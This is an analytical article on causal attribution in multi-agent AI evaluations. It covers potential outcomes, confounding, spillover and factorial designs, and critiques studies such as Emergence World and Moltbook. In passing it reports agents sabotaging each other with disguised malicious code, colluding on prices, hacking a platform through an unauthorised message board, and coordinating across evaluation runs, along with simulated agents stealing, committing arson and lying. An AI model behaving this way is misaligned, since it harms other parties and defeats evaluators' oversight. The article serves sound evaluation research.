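# Causal attribution in evaluations where AI agents interact with each other

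## What is being attributed, and what counts as a cause

Causal attribution in AI testing means working out which feature of a test produced the behaviour researchers saw. This is harder when several AI agents interact, because each agent's behaviour is partly a response to the others. If an agent lies to a business rival, the cause may be how a developer trained it, the instructions it received, something the rival did first, or rules that rewarded lying. A record of the lie is equally consistent with all of these explanations.

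### Agents, and tests with more than one of them

Most current AI agents are built around a large language model, a network trained on a large amount of text to produce text in reply to text. *Beyond Static Responses* (Haase and Pokutta, 2025) describes what designers add to the model. Memory carries information from one step to the next, and tools let the model's output run code, search the web or operate other software. Designers often also add a persona, which is a character, role or set of goals written into the instructions. Here, "model" means the trained network alone, such as a named version of Claude or GPT, and "agent" means the model together with its persona, memory and tools. Many agents can therefore run on the same model at once.

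A multi-agent evaluation puts several agents in a shared setting and records what they do to and with one another. A run is one complete execution from a fresh start, with all its agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports one such evaluation in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). It gave three copies of the same model the job of rewriting one piece of software, each into a different programming language, and did not tell them at the start that the others existed. Over four hours, the copies killed each other's processes, disabled each other's accounts and planted disguised malicious code. In another Anthropic test, between three and eight agents set prices as competing sellers, and when they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once.

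Safety researchers run such tests because good behaviour by single agents may not carry over to groups. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) describes a hacking group that had Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and then had other Claude agents carry them out. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on work on site at OpenAI, describes how the company's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Developers still publish few tests of this kind. Anderson could point to only two examples in the system cards that accompany new models: Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run rival vending businesses, and some basic capability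 tests for Claude Opus 5.

### Four candidate causes

By Anthropic's account, only three things differentiate one agent from another: its context, its scaffolding (the software around the model) and the model itself. For attribution, "context" is too coarse, since it lumps together text that the tester wrote and text that other agents produced. A finer division has four parts:

- the model, *m*;
- the persona, *p*;
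- the opponent, *o*, which covers any other agent that the agent under study meets, partner or rival;
- the environment, *e*, which covers everything else: rules, payoffs, the wording of instructions, shared records, who can contact whom, how long the test lasts.

Memory and tools have no separate letters. The tester supplies the tools and the initial contents of memory, so both count as part of *e*. Anything added to memory during a run results from all four causes.

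The sabotage among the three copies could have any of several causes. The personas had goals that could not all succeed. Each agent's opponents were wrecking its work, and the environment let every agent lock the others out. The model also seems to have mattered. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most of those with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

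### A cause is a difference between two outcomes

The standard statistical account of causation comes from work by the statistician Donald Rubin, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out in general form. Take a unit *u* (a patient, a plot of land, a pupil) and two treatments, *t* and *c*. The unit has two potential outcomes: Y_t(u), the result if it gets *t*, and Y_c(u), the result if it gets *c*. The causal effect of *t* on *u* is the difference,

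Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

Under this definition, an effect is always relative to some alternative. The claim "the persona caused the lie" is incomplete until someone specifies the alternative, which could be a particular other persona or no persona.

For an agent in a multi-agent test, write the outcome as Y(m, p, o, e). The effect of changing the model from *m* to *m′* is then

Y(m′, p, o, e) − Y(m, p, o, e),

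and the effects of persona, opponent and environment follow in the same way, by changing one letter and keeping the other three. The answer may depend on what those three are (statisticians speak of an interaction effect), so a careful statement names them as well.

In Anthropic's comparison of models, the testers replaced all three agents when they moved from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5, so each agent's opponents changed along with its own model. Either a milder model or milder opponents would produce more truces, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Comparisons between whole simulated towns of agents have the same problem on a larger scale.

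Holland adds that something can count as a cause only if the same unit could have received either treatment. In this sense, schooling can be a cause of a pupil's test score, but the pupil's race or gender cannot. The model can count as a cause if the unit is a seat in a run, because a tester can put any model in that seat. If the unit is the agent, the condition seems to rule out the model, since an agent with a different model is hardly the same agent.

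Holland's "fundamental problem of causal inference" is that nobody ever observes both potential outcomes for one unit. A child who spends the year on a new arithmetic course does not also spend that year on the old one. AI agents are at best a partial exception. A tester can wipe an agent's memory, restore the starting state and run it again with one thing changed, but models usually produce their output by random sampling, so two runs with identical settings can end differently. A difference between one run with *m* and one with *m′* may therefore be due to chance. The remedy is to average over many runs. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines an effect this way, as the expected difference in the outcome when one component of the setup changes and the rest stay fixed. From here on, Y(m, p, o, e) stands for such an average, except in discussions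 of a single run.

### The prisoner's dilemma, and a rate with no value

Many experiments on AI agents use one small game. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Ye and colleagues use the usual payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
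| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

Defecting earns a player 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so it scores higher either way. But two defectors get only 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Experimenters often repeat the game, typically for ten rounds, so that players can reward or punish earlier moves. Each player earns 30 points from ten rounds of mutual cooperation and 10 points from ten rounds of mutual defection.

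Now take an imaginary agent that cooperates 90% of the time with a cooperator and 20% of the time with a defector. How cooperative is it? If a share *q* of its opponents are cooperators, its overall rate is

0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7q.

With nine cooperators in every ten opponents the rate is 83%. With one in ten it is 27%. The agent is the same in both cases, and "its cooperation rate" has no value until somebody states the mix of opponents. Rankings suffer too. A second agent that cooperates 60% of the time with everybody looks less cooperative than the first when *q* is 0.9 and far more cooperative when *q* is 0.1. (The order flips at about 0.57.)

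Real models can be more extreme than the toy example. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on games that included the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated in the previous round, and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% and 1.0% of the time, respectively.

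Affonso's headline comparison gives each model a single cooperation rate, 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the two models did not face the same opponents. The nine strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies, while the cheaper ones also played each other. If the round-by-round figures held for any opponent, then after the opening round the two models would be about 91 points apart against a player who always cooperates and 3.5 points apart against one who always defects. Claude Opus 4.6 is more cooperative in both cases, but the size of the gap depends partly on the opponents each model faced.

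### Confounding, and what random assignment does about it

Confounding occurs when two possible causes vary together, so that the data fit either one. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, give the textbook example of a doctor who prefers one of two treatments for patients he considers sicker. That treatment will look worse even if the two work equally well.

The toy agent shows how large the error can get. Suppose models A and B both behave exactly like it, with rates of 90% with cooperators and 20% with defectors, but model A meets cooperators in 80% of its runs and model B in only 20%. Model A's overall rate is then 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 76%, and model B's is 34%. The results would show a 42-point gap, even though replacing one model with the other would change nothing.

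In real incidents, the sorting may happen without a tester. The OpenAI agents that used the message board sometimes reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were doing so, which suggests that bad conduct spread from agent to agent. But Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents exposed to misbehaving peers were probably already inclined to misbehave.

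Random assignment breaks up such packages. If a coin toss decides which model plays in each run, the toss is unrelated to the opponent or anything else about the run, including things the tester never thought to record. In the example, if half the pool were cooperators, both models would meet cooperators about half the time and score about 55%. With 100 runs per model, chance alone will typically make the shares of cooperators they meet differ by about seven percentage points, which moves the comparison by about five points. With 10,000 runs each, that error falls to about half a point. A tester who controls the whole setup can also remove this particular imbalance by giving both models the same list of opponents.

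Random assignment lets evaluators estimate the effect only of what is assigned. If model A always has a friendly persona and model B always has a ruthless one, any difference in outcomes could come from the model, the persona, or both, and no number of runs will show which.

### Spillover

The argument so far has assumed that one unit's outcome does not depend on another unit's treatment. Statisticians usually assume this too, and call it "no interference". *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* illustrates the assumption with a study of breastfeeding and infant weight. One baby's weight does not normally depend on whether another baby is breastfed, but in crowded conditions it could, if babies who aren't breastfed catch infections more easily and pass them on. Each infant's potential outcome then has to be defined by the treatments of all the infants in the household.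 *Designs for Vaccine Studies* points out that interference is normal for infectious diseases, because vaccinating one person changes the risk for others.

A treatment given to one agent can also affect another. This effect is called spillover, and it is how interaction between agents shows up in multi-agent tests. Suppose two of the toy agents are paired and have settled into mutual defection, each cooperating 20% of the time. One is then given a persona that makes it always cooperate, and its partner responds by cooperating 90% of the time. A researcher who compares the two agents within that run finds rates of 100% and 90% and concludes that the persona adds 10 percentage points. But compared with a run in which neither agent had the persona, the treated agent rose by 80 points and the untreated one by 70. The untreated agent was useless as a control because the treatment affected it too.

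The letter *o* in Y(m, p, o, e) covers this case, since the opponent has its own model and persona and the tester may have changed either. Holding *o* fixed fixes the opponent's identity but not its behavior, and an opponent that is itself an AI agent will respond differently to *m′* than to *m*. The measured effect of changing the model then includes that difference in response and everything that followed from it.

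Vaccine researchers often make a weaker assumption called partial interference, under which people can affect each other within a group, such as a village, but not between groups. The natural counterpart for AI agents is to assume that they can affect each other within a run but not between runs. Starting each run fresh usually ensures this, but the assumption has failed at least once. Anderson relays a report from the UK AI Security Institute that copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs.

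### What generally happens, and what happened this time

In a case that began in 2014, more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Dawid and Musio use the case to separate the general claim that Lipitor can cause diabetes from the specific claim that it caused diabetes in these women. The plaintiffs had to prove the general claim first, then the specific one. The court held that they had not established the general claim for doses up to 40 mg, left it open for 80 mg, and found the specific claim unproven in the two test cases.

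Statisticians distinguish the effects of causes from the causes of effects. Everything defined above, from potential outcomes to random assignment, helps answer the general question of what effects this persona, or this model, tends to produce. The specific question is whether one known event caused another. For example, we may know that a patient took a drug and has diabetes, but not whether the drug caused the diabetes. John Stuart Mill warned in 1843 that specific questions are much harder to investigate than general ones, and *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) revives his warning.

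Suppose a competitive persona raises the frequency of sabotage from 20 runs in 100 to 50. A well-designed experiment can establish that effect, which answers the general question. But in any one of the 50 runs, sabotage may have occurred even without the persona, and the experiment does not reveal which runs those are. Investigating a single failure therefore requires a different procedure, such as that of *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which takes the failed run, regenerates one of its steps and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts.

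## How causes get mixed when whole societies of agents are compared

Some of the best-known results on AI agents come from comparing whole societies, such as a town of agents that run on one model and a town of agents that run on another. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind from the start-up Emergence AI. The researchers set up five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents, and planned to run them for 15 days. Four towns ran on a single model each, and the fifth ran on a mixture of the four. All five had the same roles, rules, tools and starting resources, so the model seems to be the only possible explanation for any difference between them.

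### What happened in the five towns

Each agent had a name, a role such as "risk researcher" or "conflict mediator", a memory and more than 120 tools. Its energy drained constantly, and it died if the energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned by presenting their achievements to one another. They could also pass laws at a town hall. Three tools let an agent punch another agent, steal its credits and set fire to a building. The tool descriptions labelled all three acts criminal or illegal, but the software did not block them.

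The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own account of the study, and the rest from Akkil and colleagues.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | moderate number, 55–85% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | few proposals before the town died out |
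| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | none |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | most votes of all, approval near 55% |

Journalists read the results as a ranking of the models' characters. In Fortune, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) called Claude "the safest" in its headline. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports a different explanation from the researchers, that the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. There was no town with a shorter schedule for comparison, and the Grok agents were hitting each other within hours of the start.

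The design is broadly sound as a test of whole towns. Replacing the model in all ten agents is an ordinary experimental treatment, with the town as the unit. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that its broad outcome stayed the same across runs. So the choice of model for all the agents probably decides whether this particular town thrives or collapses. Problems arise when someone uses these results to draw conclusions about a single agent.

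### The neighbours change with the model

In their list of limitations, Akkil and colleagues decline to make causal claims about the models. Their definition of the crime measure is less careful, because it treats a high count under identical rules as a sign that the model, not the environment, is the cause. But the neighbours changed along with the model, as they did in Anthropic's comparison of truces. An agent in the Grok town had nine Grok neighbours, while one in the Claude town had nine Claude neighbours.

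Akkil and colleagues report that Kade, the risk researcher, broke the rules in 0.07% of its actions when it ran on Claude in the mixed town and in 3.6% when it ran on Grok in the all-Grok town. They conclude that violation rates depend on the model and not the role. However, the two conditions they compare, Y(Claude, *p*, mixed neighbours, *e*) and Y(Grok, *p*, nine Grok neighbours, *e*), differ in both the model and the neighbours.

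To split the gap, one would need *x*, the rate that Kade would have shown on Grok in the mixed town:

3.6 − 0.07 = (3.6 − *x*) + (*x* − 0.07).

Here (3.6 − *x*) is the effect of the neighbours on a Grok agent, and (*x* − 0.07) is the effect of the model among mixed neighbours. Nobody ran Kade on Grok in the mixed town, so *x* is unknown. If *x* were 0.4%, the average for the three Grok agents that lived in the mixed town, the neighbours would account for 3.2 points and the model for 0.3. If *x* were 3.6%, the model would account for the whole difference.

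The environment may matter too, even though it hardly varied. The instructions listed punching among the ways to regain "influence", while adding that violence was criminal. The description of the arson tool told agents to use it only if "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Every town had this wording, so it cannot explain the differences between towns on its own. It could help explain them if one model tends to play along with such wording and another does not, which would be an interaction effect. The instructions did differ in one line, which named the model that powered the agent.

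### Fewer crimes among strangers

Akkil and colleagues also compare each model's rate of violations per action in its own town with its rate in the mixed one. This holds the model fixed and changes the neighbours, so it comes closer to isolating the neighbours' effect.

| Model | Own town | Mixed town | Violations in mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (3 agents in the mixed town) | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219 |
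| Grok 4.1 Fast (3) | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini (2) | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2) | 0% | 0.04% | 3 |

Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations. The Grok agents' rate fell more than tenfold, which Akkil and colleagues put down to restraint by a "low-violation majority". (Elsewhere they write that the two Claude agents in the same town faced a "high-violation majority".)

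A drop of that size does not require any norms. Suppose an agent starts *a* unprovoked attacks a day and also answers a share *r* of the attacks it suffers. In a town of identical agents, each suffers as many attacks as it makes, so the daily number *v* satisfies

*v* = *a* + *rv*, which gives *v* = *a*/(1 − *r*).

With *a* = 1 and *r* = 0.9, that is ten attacks a day. The same agent makes one attack a day in a town where nobody attacks it. Retaliation was common in the Grok town's log. Blackbox punched Anchor, Anchor punched back in the same minute, and chains of retaliation went on for the rest of the run. But Flora and Mira were violent neighbours, so retaliation can explain the Grok agents' good behaviour in the mixed town only if those two mostly left them alone. The logs that Akkil and colleagues released should be enough to check whether they did.

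Other things changed along with the neighbours. The 4.6% is an average over all ten roles, while the 0.4% covers only three: the agent scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. The list of models for the Grok town also specifies a "non-reasoning" version, a label missing from the mixed town's list, though the omission may just be shorthand.

### The "normative drift" claim

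The Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed one. Emergence AI takes this as a sign that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Akkil and colleagues call the pattern normative drift, meaning that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of the population around it. They also argue that safety is a property of the whole system of agents, but because that is a claim about groups, it would need evidence from many groups.

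The evidence for drift in Claude is three acts out of 8,168, all by Kade on day 10. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and twice burned the library. Lovely, the other Claude agent, made no threats and stole nothing.

If Kade's true violation rate had been 3 in 4,122 actions in both towns, its 1,826 actions in the Claude town would contain 1.33 violations on average, and its clean record there would have a probability of e^(−1.33), or about 26%. This calculation treats the three violations as independent, which they plainly were not. If they count as one episode, the chance of a clean record rises to 64%. The other nine agents in the Claude town committed no crimes either, which strengthens the case that something about the mixed town mattered, though only one of them, Lovely's counterpart, had a role that Claude also played in the mixed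 town.

Flora's arson is a likely cause of Kade's behaviour, but retaliating against one agent is different from learning a norm. If Kade had learned a norm of stealing, we would expect it to steal from agents other than Flora, and it did not.

### In the mixed town, every role belongs to one model

Comparing models inside the mixed town avoids some of these problems, since all ten agents lived through the same events, but the models were given different roles. Claude played the risk researcher and the community anchor, whose role text describes it as the city's "memory and conscience". Gemini played the resource strategist, whose role text suggests using resources to "destabilize rivals", along with the behaviour analyst and the conflict mediator. If the Claude agents behaved better, their roles could be the reason.

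The Gemini agents show that the model alone does not determine how often an agent breaks the rules, because their rates varied thirteenfold. Flora, the strategist, broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions, Mira, the analyst, in 3.1%, and Anchor, the mediator, in 0.6%. The role texts don't easily explain these differences either, since Anchor's is the one that openly recommends "physical confrontations". Where the agents went, whom they met, what had already happened to them and luck may all have contributed.

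### Deaths, and a single run

A town's crime total depends on how long any of its agents remain. The Gemini town had 683 crimes and the Grok town had 183, but the Grok town lasted only about four days, and both averaged about 46 crimes a day.

In the mixed town, crime rose steeply until 8 April and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the population had begun to restrain itself. Emergence AI reports that the plateau came when seven of the ten agents died, which is a simpler explanation. The deaths were also selective. Kade and Lovely seem to have been among the three survivors, so the town would have become more peaceful even if no agent had changed its behaviour. The Grok agents' low rate may also be partly due to timing. The three of them took 2,277 actions in total, just over half as many as Kade alone, so they probably died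 early or acted rarely. If they died early, they missed the worst of the arson, which rose from 3 buildings on day 4 to 12 on day 12.

All these figures come from one "representative" run per town. Akkil and colleagues note that the numbers varied between runs, but without knowing by how much, we can't tell whether Gemini's fall from 5.3% to 4.2% is larger than the usual difference between two runs of the same town. The thousands of actions within a run don't solve this, because they share one history and so aren't independent.

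### Errors in measurement

A measurement can mislead even when the behaviour is the same. In the Claude town of ten agents, a proposal passed automatically at 70% support, with the proposer counted in favour, so six more votes were enough. The town averaged 5.7 recorded votes per proposal, so voting seems usually to have stopped before everybody had voted. The 98% approval rate looks like conformity, and Akkil and colleagues describe it as rubber-stamping, but it leaves out any objections from agents who hadn't voted.

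Deception is harder to count than votes. Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check all 70,489 logged actions for lies. They then audited the actions it flagged against the records of credits, votes and actions.

| Town | Confirmed | False alarm | Impossible to check | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18, plus 11 declared experiments | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Gemini | 5 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
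| Grok | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 12 | 7 | 9 | 28 |

Before the audit, the Claude and mixed towns look equally dishonest. Afterwards the Claude town is well ahead, mostly because agents pleaded that they had no credits left while the ledger showed otherwise. (The 11 experiments were deliberate falsehoods that agents spread to test the town's response. Akkil and colleagues leave open whether those count as violations.)

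The classifier's error rate depends on how the agents in a town behave, which distorts comparisons between towns more than a uniform error rate would. One common mistake was to flag a truthful complaint about theft or arson as a fabrication, and this mistake cannot happen in a town with no theft or arson. The classifier also belongs to the same model family as the agents in the Gemini town, which may bias its results, but nobody has measured this. The audit covered only actions that the classifier had flagged, so it could not show how many lies the classifier had missed.

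The audited counts also complicate the normative drift explanation. Claude agents committed 18 confirmed deceptions in the Claude town and none in the mixed town. By this measure they behaved better in the mixed town, but it had only two Claude agents, and the Claude town's 29 flags came from only about six episodes.

Even the crime counts are inconsistent, although each crime has a dedicated tool. Emergence AI reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, but the breakdown by agent adds up to 237. Depending on who committed the other 115, Flora and Mira's share could be from 61% to 94%. The breakdown lists 28 acts of arson by Flora, but a narrative appendix to the same paper lists 56. One of Kade's three violations was a threat, which is not on the list of acts the breakdown is supposed to count.

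### Moltbook, where nobody assigned anything

The researchers in Emergence World knew which model ran each agent, but outsiders usually do not know this on Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit that opened to AI agents in January 2026. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that each agent may run on one or more models, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, and that its owner writes its persona into files that are kept on a private machine and cannot be read from the site.

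Researchers disagree about how much humans are involved in Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats it as a society with no human users in the loop. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners can write spam or manipulation into an agent's files, so a harmful post need not reflect the agent's own intent. It also notes that some people bypassed the checks meant to keep humans out. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that a security firm found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed.

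Li tries to detect human steering from the timing of an agent's posts. The software behind most Moltbook agents activates them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent running without human input should post at regular intervals. Li divides the standard deviation of these intervals by their mean. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours give about 0.1, while intervals of 0.1, 0.2, 12 and 0.1 hours give well over 1. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classes the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. None of six viral themes, including a crustacean religion and manifestos against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous account.

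This method can detect a person prompting an agent by hand, but it misses an owner who writes a religion into the persona file and then lets the agent run on its schedule. Li's main check on the method is a 44-hour shutdown, after which agents had to log in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, and Li infers that human-operated agents came back first. But Li also reports that the share of regular accounts jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart, which Li attributes to scheduled agents resuming without human help before the operators returned. The two explanations contradict each other, which weakens the support for the 15.3% and 54.8% figures.

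The environment's influence was easier to see in the phrase "my human", which appeared in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown. The platform's instruction file included a suggestion that agents share something they had helped "your human" with, though some readers took the phrase as a sign of attachment.

*Form Without Function* (2026) generalises this kind of reasoning. It attributes behaviour that shifted when the platform changed its instructions, such as posting volume, to the instructions, and behaviour that persisted, such as a sycophantic tone, to the models. A sudden shift after a rule change is fair evidence that the rule caused it, if nothing else changed at the time. Persistence is weaker evidence that the model is the cause, because the owners' persona files may have stayed the same too. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*,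 avoided the problem by copying Moltbook personas into a closed simulation and rotating the models across them.

Changes in design can remove most of these confounds and reduce the others:

| Confound | Where it appears | Design step |
|---|---|---|
| Model and neighbours change together | Kade on Claude and on Grok | Change one agent's model and keep the other nine agents' models and roles |
| Each role belongs to one model | Mixed town | Rotate models across roles |
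| Instructions change with the model | Agents learn which model powers them | Leave the model's name out |
| Chance differences between runs | One reported run per town | Run each condition many times and report the spread |
| Deaths change who is observed | Grok and mixed towns | Compare a fixed period before the first death, or switch death off |
| Classifier error differs between towns | Deception counts | Audit random samples of flagged and unflagged actions from every town |
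| Unknown models and hidden human steering | Moltbook | Assign and record models and personas on a closed platform |

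## Factorial designs for separating model, persona and rules

Changing one agent's model while its neighbours keep theirs measures the model's effect for one persona, one group of neighbours and one set of rules. The effect may differ with another persona or other rules, and in experiments on language models it often does. To test for this with a factorial design, the tester picks two or more factors, such as the model and the persona, picks some levels of each, such as model A and model B, and runs the combinations.

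### Crossing two factors

Two models and two personas make four combinations, or cells. Suppose that in each cell an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in 100 separate runs, always against the same fixed opponent, and cooperates at these rates:

| | Neutral persona | Ruthless persona | Effect of the ruthless persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 80% | 20% | −60 points |
| **Model B** | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
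| **Effect of moving from A to B** | −20 points | +30 points | |

The main effect of the model is the average of −20 and +30, which is +5 points. The main effect of the persona is the average of −60 and −10, which is −35. The interaction effect is the difference between the model's two effects, 30 − (−20) = 50 points. The persona's two effects give the same answer: −10 − (−60) = 50. (Some textbooks halve this figure.)

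Model B is 20 points less cooperative with the neutral persona and 30 points more cooperative with the ruthless one. A reader who saw only the main effect of +5 points would miss this difference. The +5 also depends on giving the two personas equal weight. If 90% of the agents in use have the neutral persona, the average effect of choosing model B is 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 30 = −15 points. The average effect is negative whenever the neutral share is above 60%.

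A common shortcut is to start from a baseline and change one thing at a time. Model A with the neutral persona cooperates 80% of the time. Switching only the model to B lowers cooperation by 20 points, and switching only the persona to ruthless lowers it by 60. If the two effects simply added up, model B with the ruthless persona would cooperate 80 − 20 − 60 = 0% of the time. It actually cooperates 50% of the time, which evaluators can find out only by testing that fourth combination.

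Crossing the factors also uses runs efficiently, because all 400 count towards both main effects. Interaction effects are harder to measure. With 100 runs per cell, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 4.5 points for the model's main effect and 9 points for the interaction effect. An effect of 50 points is still easy to detect, but halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. A small study's failure to find an interaction effect is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

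### Two changes that work only together

In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) tested four small open models in a two-by-two design. Each run had four agents, playing an industrialist, the government, an environmental activist and citizens. Each agent chose once between a green action, such as clean production, and its opposite, such as pollution. The two factors were whether the agents received personas describing their motives, and whether they saw the full payoff table or had to infer the incentives from a story.

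The outcome was whether the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could have done better by changing only its own choice. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the equilibrium was for everyone to take the harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B reached equilibrium in those scenarios at these rates, with 60 runs per cell:

| | Payoffs hidden | Payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Personas** | 0% | 0% |
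| **No personas** | 0% | 90% |

Neither removing the personas nor showing the payoffs had any effect alone, but doing both added 90 points. The usual formula gives each factor a main effect of 45 points by averaging 0 and 90, although neither change had an effect of 45 points in any condition. The interaction effect is 90 points.

In the other 41 scenarios, where the equilibrium was for everyone to take the green action, removing personas and making payoffs visible together lowered the equilibrium rate. With payoffs hidden, Qwen2.5-32B reached equilibrium in 89.3% of runs with personas and 96.1% without them. With payoffs visible, it did so in 74.6% of runs with personas and 16.6% without them. The effect of the two changes also depended on the model. In the 12 harmful-equilibrium scenarios, Qwen2.5-7B's equilibrium rate rose to 65% when both changes were made, but the rates for Llama-3.1-8B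 and Mistral-7B stayed at 0% in all four conditions.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas override incentives, but their prompt without a persona also told agents to "choose an action based on the payoff information provided", an instruction the persona prompt lacked. So either the persona suppressed attention to payoffs or the instruction created it. A factorial design cannot separate two things that change together within one factor, so the instruction would have to be a separate factor, crossed with the persona. One of the seven alternative persona wordings they tried did tell agents to put payoffs first, but they analyzed the wordings by counting how many different outcomes each scenario produced (2.2 to 2.4 on average), which does not show what effect that instruction had.

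The 16.6% figure also fits poorly with the paper's explanation, because if these agents had simply become better at following payoffs, they should have reached the green equilibrium more often. The paper's breakdown by type of equilibrium also has an error. In the cell with visible payoffs and no personas, it classes 88.6% of Qwen2.5-32B's equilibria as harmful. But 34 of the 88 equilibria in that cell came from scenarios where the harmful outcome is not an equilibrium, so the share cannot exceed 61%.

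The zeros also need careful interpretation, because an equilibrium requires all four agents to choose correctly. If each agent independently did so 40% of the time, the group would succeed in only 2.6% of runs, and about one in five batches of 60 runs would contain no successes. A persona could therefore change individual choices a great deal while the group's observed success rate stayed at zero.

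### The same game in different units

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) crossed more factors: five models, ten payoff scales, five languages and four pairings of personas. Ten repeats of each combination made 10,000 games of ten rounds each. In every game, two copies of the same model played each other, each with a one-line persona that was either cooperative or selfish.

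The prompt presented the prisoner's dilemma as a police interrogation in which the agents were to keep their penalties of 0, 2, 6 or 10 low. The scale factor multiplied all the penalties by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. Standard game theory predicts that this will not change the agents' choices, just as quoting prices in cents instead of dollars should not change what people buy.

The prediction failed for every model. Grok 4.20 cooperated 27% of the time at one scale and 91% at another, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranged only from 37% to 45%. The models' cooperation rates often moved in opposite directions, so the average over all five varied by only 15 points across the scales, compared with 25 for the typical model.

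The units even changed what the personas did. This table gives the cooperation rate with the cooperative persona minus the rate with the selfish one:

| Model | Scales 0.01 and 0.1 | Scales 0.25 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 points | +21 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |

When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if they were told to be selfish. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini followed the instruction, but Qwen and Grok still did the opposite. Over the whole grid, Qwen cooperated 7% of the time with the cooperative persona and 80% with the selfish one. Han and colleagues suspect that the interrogation story caused the reversal, because "cooperative" could mean helping the police. A sixth model, reported separately because its provider had labelled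 it a preview, followed the instruction whatever the size of the penalties.

A main effect can depend heavily on which levels the tester chooses, as Claude's figures show. Averaged over all ten scales, the cooperative persona raises Claude's cooperation by 12 points. A tester who used only the smallest and largest scales would have found persona effects of −21.1 and +21.1 points, which average to a main effect of zero.

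Each model played only against copies of itself, so the partner changed along with the model, as in the simulated towns. The first round avoids this problem because neither player has seen a move yet. Across the scales, first-round cooperation varied by 76 points for Grok, 37 for Gemini and 18 for Claude, compared with 62, 19 and 9 points in later rounds. The first-round figures are somewhat inflated because they come from a ninth as many decisions, but they are large enough to show that the units affected these models before a partner's moves could.

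The language factor has the same flaw as the persona factor in the climate game. The Arabic and Chinese prompts described the numbers as penalties but told the agents to maximise their reward. Han and colleagues kept this mistake to match an earlier study, so they treat the five language versions as five different prompts and do not attribute differences between them to language.

### A trait or the words for it

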